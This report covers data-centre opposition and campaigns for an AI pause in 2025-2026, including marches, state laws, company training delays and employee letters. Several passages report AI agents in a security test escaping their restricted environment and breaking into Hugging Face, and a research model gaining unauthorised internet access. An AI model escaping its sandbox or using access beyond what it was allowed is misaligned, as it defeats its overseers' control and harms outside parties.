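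Demand hasn't weakened either. Companies leased a record 13.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity in North America in the third quarter, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Three of the four busiest markets were in Texas.

The cancellations are large even compared with this boom. Cleanview estimates that developers have started projects this year that will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip. Cancellations reached $260 billion by September, roughly one dollar for every four started. The comparison is loose, since many of the cancelled projects would not have started this year and some may never have found the money or the power. Opposition has removed many planned sites, but the total has kept growing.

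That could change if the pauses spread to enough states. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised one, and they hold 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity. They apparently include Texas, where the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium. Any effect on computing capacity would take time to appear, because most of the pledges would affect only projects that haven't broken ground, and a data centre that opens today was decided on about two years ago.

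Whether moving a project counts as failure depends on what its opponents wanted. A resident worried about noise gets what they wanted if the data centre is built two counties away. Someone worried about electricity bills may gain little, because the new site could draw on the same grid. People who want less AI gain nothing when a project moves. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt new data centres across the country until Congress passes safeguards against the dangers of AI, but it has not become law. A national ban would stop companies from moving projects to another state, though they could still build abroad.

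## What have campaigns for an AI pause changed?

Campaigners who want AI companies to stop training more powerful models have not won a general pause. They have no permit to contest, as opponents of data centres do, so they need either a new law or the companies' agreement. Since they began campaigning, California and New York have passed AI safety laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed some of their own training. Advocacy groups can claim real credit for the laws. Security failures and alarm among the companies' own staff seem to have influenced the training decisions more than marches did.

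### From an open letter to marches

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). No company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, a few months later. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

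Two activists went on hunger strike in 2025. Guido Reichstadter fasted for 30 days to demand that Anthropic stop working towards human-level AI until safeguards existed. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, found no report that the company talked to him. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026). In January 2026, a journalist asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about a collective pause, and he answered, "I think so."

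Trazzi now leads Stop the AI Race, which demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing if every other major company credibly does the same. PauseAI, founded in 2023, has groups in 17 countries and wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced models. On its *About Us* page, Pull the Plug, a British group that launched in January 2026, says it is not against AI and asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be binding.

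The marches have been small, as the table shows. Where news reports disagree about a crowd, it gives both figures.

| Date | City | Organiser | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | London | PauseAI | A few dozen |
| February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | 300 at the peak, 500 over the day |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Over 200, or about 400 |
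| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen, or "dozens" |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | "Hundreds" |

The London protests clearly grew between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, as Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported at the time. Growth since then is less certain. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) put the November march at roughly 1,000 people, but News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) and Yeni Şafak both reported hundreds. Reporters' estimates can easily differ by a factor of two. For the July march in San Francisco, Financial Express reported about 400 people and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march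 to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200.

Crowds in San Francisco got smaller. About two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce in September (Torrez 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), and about as many rallied outside OpenAI in October (KQED 2026, *Freeze AI Now*). Both events fell on working days, while the July march was on a Saturday. The October rally was one of many that day, because Irreplaceable, a group founded in August by climate, civil rights and union leaders, had called a walkout in 50 American cities.

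PauseAI gained volunteers mostly after alarming news. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups then doubled to about 100 a week, according to *Pull the plug*, a Guardian article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That week 681 people signed up, nearly 14 times the weekly rate before the Hugging Face attack. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and these probably account for some of the increase.

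As with GM crops in Europe, a shock brought people to activists who were already organised. Without PauseAI, many of those 681 people might have had no group to turn to. But the campaign seems to have gained more from the warning than it contributed to it.

### Laws and bills

The table below sorts the main responses by what they changed. It leaves out the events of 2023, which came before any sizeable marches.

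| Response | Kind of change | What else was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laws in California and New York, 2025 | Law | Lobbying by advocacy groups |
| Senate vote against a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Law (a proposal blocked) | State officials, child-safety groups, musicians |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September 2026 | Company practice | Security incidents |
| Anthropic's delayed training run, announced November 2026 | Company practice | Fear of theft, rising alarm about AI agents |
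| Statements by company leaders and the British prime minister, 2026 | Promise | Warnings from employees, a cyberattack |
| Bill to ban superintelligence, September 2026 | Attention | The news of the summer |

Only the first two count as policy outcomes in the strict sense.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to guard their largest models against catastrophic misuse, submit to outside audits and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Neither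 SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits what a company may train.

Advocacy groups, including the youth organisation Encode, formally sponsored and lobbied for both Californian bills. The marches can't have contributed much, because they drew only dozens of people at the time. SB 53 may not change much inside the companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy the law and kept a separate one for its real policy. Keeping two documents isn't necessarily illegal, but it means the law does little to control how a company behaves.

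In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. State attorneys general and governors from both parties had objected to it, as had child-safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI copies of their voices. Campaigners worried about extinction were a small part of that coalition, and they were defending existing rules, which is easier than changing them. The dispute has continued. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and members of Congress have since proposed limiting state laws in return for some federal rules.

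The bill closest to the campaigners' demand is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason magazine that November, it would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law, and Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The campaign now has some of the political allies that Harrison found missing in 2023, but they are far from a majority.

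Britain has promised more AI regulation than it has passed. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but in early 2026 Transformer reported that Britain still lacked even the most basic AI regulation. Late in the year, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for urgent regulation, according to ETV Bharat, after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits. The timing suggests that the attack prompted the call. Hundreds of people then marched towards Downing Street on 5 December to demand legislation, with support from Amnesty International and other groups (News, *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The march was reasonably timed, since Burnham has said he agrees but hasn't yet acted.

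### Pauses inside the companies

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was stopping part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

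The second pause began three days after about two dozen people marched from OpenAI's headquarters, but the company's explanation is more convincing than the idea that the march caused it. Engineers needed to fix a specific fault, and training resumed once they had changed the safeguards. The marchers had wanted much more. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), they called for a global treaty and asked San Francisco's mayor to declare a state of emergency over AI.

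Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company needed time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions). Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report.

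Anthropic disclosed the delay in a document for investors dated 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, so the two large London marches that followed cannot have caused it. In the document, Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft. Earlier protests could have contributed, but so could the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public.

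Six weeks also buys much less time than it sounds. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that predicts the course of AI, estimated in December 2026 that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Taking the middle of that range, each day of postponement takes about

42 ÷ 2.5 = 17 days of delay

One probable reason for the small effect is that Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work are continuing. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds up, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it would have to be too low by a factor of ten for the delay to slow progress by a month. The delay could still be worthwhile, perhaps mainly for security, if Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop a rival from stealing the finished model.

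Tech Trenches is more sceptical and argues that outsiders can't check the delay, because Anthropic set both the original date and the new one. Investors apparently didn't regard the delay as costly. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

### Pressure from employees

The companies' own staff have probably influenced them more than marchers have. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing, or "pacing", automated AI research. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter was easy to endorse because the employees did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. In September Amodei went further and called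 on the industry to slow down.

Employees have influenced an AI company before. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. A company can ignore a march more easily than it can replace its best researchers. The San Francisco marchers seem to have understood this, since they urged employees at OpenAI and Anthropic to resign, but there is no evidence that anyone has resigned because of a march.

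Pause campaigners may also have helped the employees indirectly, by making "pacing" sound moderate. This would be a radical flank effect, although the animal rights experiment did not find that a more extreme demand clearly helped moderates. The word may have helped simply because it let people sign without agreeing that a pause was necessary.

Anger about data centres also reached people who had never worried about extinction. In a September conversation published as ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that this anger merged with safety fears after the Hugging Face attack, and that Sanders did more than anyone to convince the left that the dangers were real. Data-centre groups from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff joined the December march, which supports her first claim. The November elections may add to the pressure, but voters passed local measures that restricted buildings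 rather than AI models.

### Why the 2023 letter failed where other demands won

Pi and colleagues compared the pause letter with 42 other disputes over AI, including lawsuits, strikes and campaigns against facial recognition. They began with 87 candidates from news reports, earlier research and a public database of AI incidents. They kept those in which people made a specific demand of a specific company or authority, and stopped adding cases when further ones taught them nothing new. They found that companies and authorities usually pushed back in one or more of six ways.

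| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions |
| Deny or play down the harm | A New Jersey school treated fake nude images of its pupils as a closed matter |
| Restrict who can object, or how | Google's cloud contract with Israel's government prevents it from withdrawing its services |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called an algorithm for grading exams "robust" |
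| Withhold information | Idaho claimed that its formula for disability benefits was a trade secret |
| Concede a little, or delay | Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the formula and had not finished by 2026 |

Idaho's delay resembles the appeasement that earlier research found in autocracies, except that a court had ordered the change. None of the six responses fits the case of the hunger striker outside Anthropic, who apparently got no answer. Pi and colleagues could record only responses that somebody had made public. Silence may be common, and in the Argentine experiment it made people less angry.

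They identified five things that helped campaigns win: harm that people could trace to someone, a visible coalition, a cheap alternative for the target, an authority that could enforce a decision, and good framing of the problem. Strength in one did not make up for a lack of another.

The British exam dispute of 2020 had nearly all the conditions that help a protest succeed. An algorithm had downgraded almost 40 per cent of A-level grades, and students knew who had chosen it. The government could use teachers' assessments instead, and it gave in within days. The pause letter had many famous supporters, but the harm it warned of was in the future, and its demand threatened the whole industry's business. Pi and colleagues conclude that campaigners in that position may do better by first collecting evidence and winning procedural rights, such as access to official documents.

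The comparison is persuasive, but it can't prove the explanation, because the five factors came from the same 43 cases. Those cases were also well-documented disputes, which probably had more publicity than most. Events since publication offer a rough test. In June 2026 the harm was still mostly hypothetical. By July OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, and in November California sued OpenAI over the attack, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the lack of a traceable harm had been holding the campaign back, companies should have started making more concessions after July, and they did. The demand still threatens their business, which may be why they have given up weeks of time rather than accepted a general pause.

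Governments have a similar reason to refuse. Amodei's objection is that a pause would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Roussel and colleagues used game theory to argue that a country could still gain by pausing. They set the value of winning the race safely at 1, and assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In a simplified version with two equal countries, where the loser gets nothing, a country that pauses alongside its rival has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. If it races while the rival pauses, suppose it wins unless catastrophe strikes. With C as the cost of a catastrophe, racing is worth

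0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C

This falls below 0.5 once C is greater than about 2.3, so each country would keep to a pause if it thought losing control of AI would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good.

In this account, campaigners can make a pause more likely by convincing governments that the danger is large, even if nobody grants their demand at the time. But the countries must trust each other, because a country that expects its rival to race may race too. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter.

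### Do voluntary commitments help or placate?

Much of what governments and companies offered after the 2023 letter was voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. In October President Biden changed policy by ordering developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. At the next one, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety plans and not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. At the Paris summit in 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a general declaration. Pi and colleagues credit the letter with stimulating discussion of regulation in 2023, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity would have prompted some of it anyway.

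Supporters of such commitments argue that they come faster than laws and can lead to laws. SB 53 made it compulsory to publish the kind of safety plan that companies had promised in Seoul. Campaigners can also cite a promise when they criticise a company. At a small London protest in the summer of 2025, PauseAI accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model before publishing full safety information, and 60 British parliamentarians later signed a letter making the same complaint. Google denied the accusation.

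Companies can also withdraw a promise when it becomes burdensome. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and critics cited the decision in a statement that The Next Web covered that November. By June Anthropic had promised to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of the rivals will always refuse. That is probably right for now, but the pledge is also very close to what Stop the AI Race asks for. A conditional promise has little effect until everyone makes it, and then it could matter a great deal. The group therefore needs rival companies, including Chinese ones, to make matching promises, and it needs a way to check that they keep them.

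Access for outside inspectors has the same strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic let four researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spend 11 weeks at the company. In November they reported that Anthropic was developing AI roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, which the public might not otherwise have learned. But Anthropic removed the most important data from the report and can decide how much inspectors see, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An inspector with a legal right of access could have insisted on more.

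Experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest that Anthropic's delay alone would weaken support for laws less than an industry-wide code would. Amodei has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants mandatory outside testing and opposes stripping states of their power to require more. But President Trump said in the autumn that he wanted companies to police themselves, and every visible act of restraint by a company makes that position easier to defend.

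Campaigning has not clearly fallen after any of these responses so far. PauseAI formed in the same year as the White House promises. London's first sizeable march came after the Californian and New York laws of 2025. San Francisco's July march was at least as large as the one in March, although Anthropic had made its conditional promise in between. The San Francisco protests were tiny both three days before OpenAI's second pause and after it. Five days after Anthropic announced its delay, hundreds marched in London. A different group had organised the larger march two weeks earlier, so the difference in size is weak evidence of the delay's effect. In November more than 1,000 people, by the organisers' count, signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

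These comparisons don't rule out a calming effect from the responses. Frightening news kept arriving throughout 2026, and the protests might have grown faster without the responses. The polls don't rule it out either. In 2023, 43 per cent of respondents in a YouGov survey were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and about 60 per cent supported a six-month pause. A later survey found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. Because the surveys asked different questions, the small rise from 60 to 64 per cent doesn't show that concern grew.
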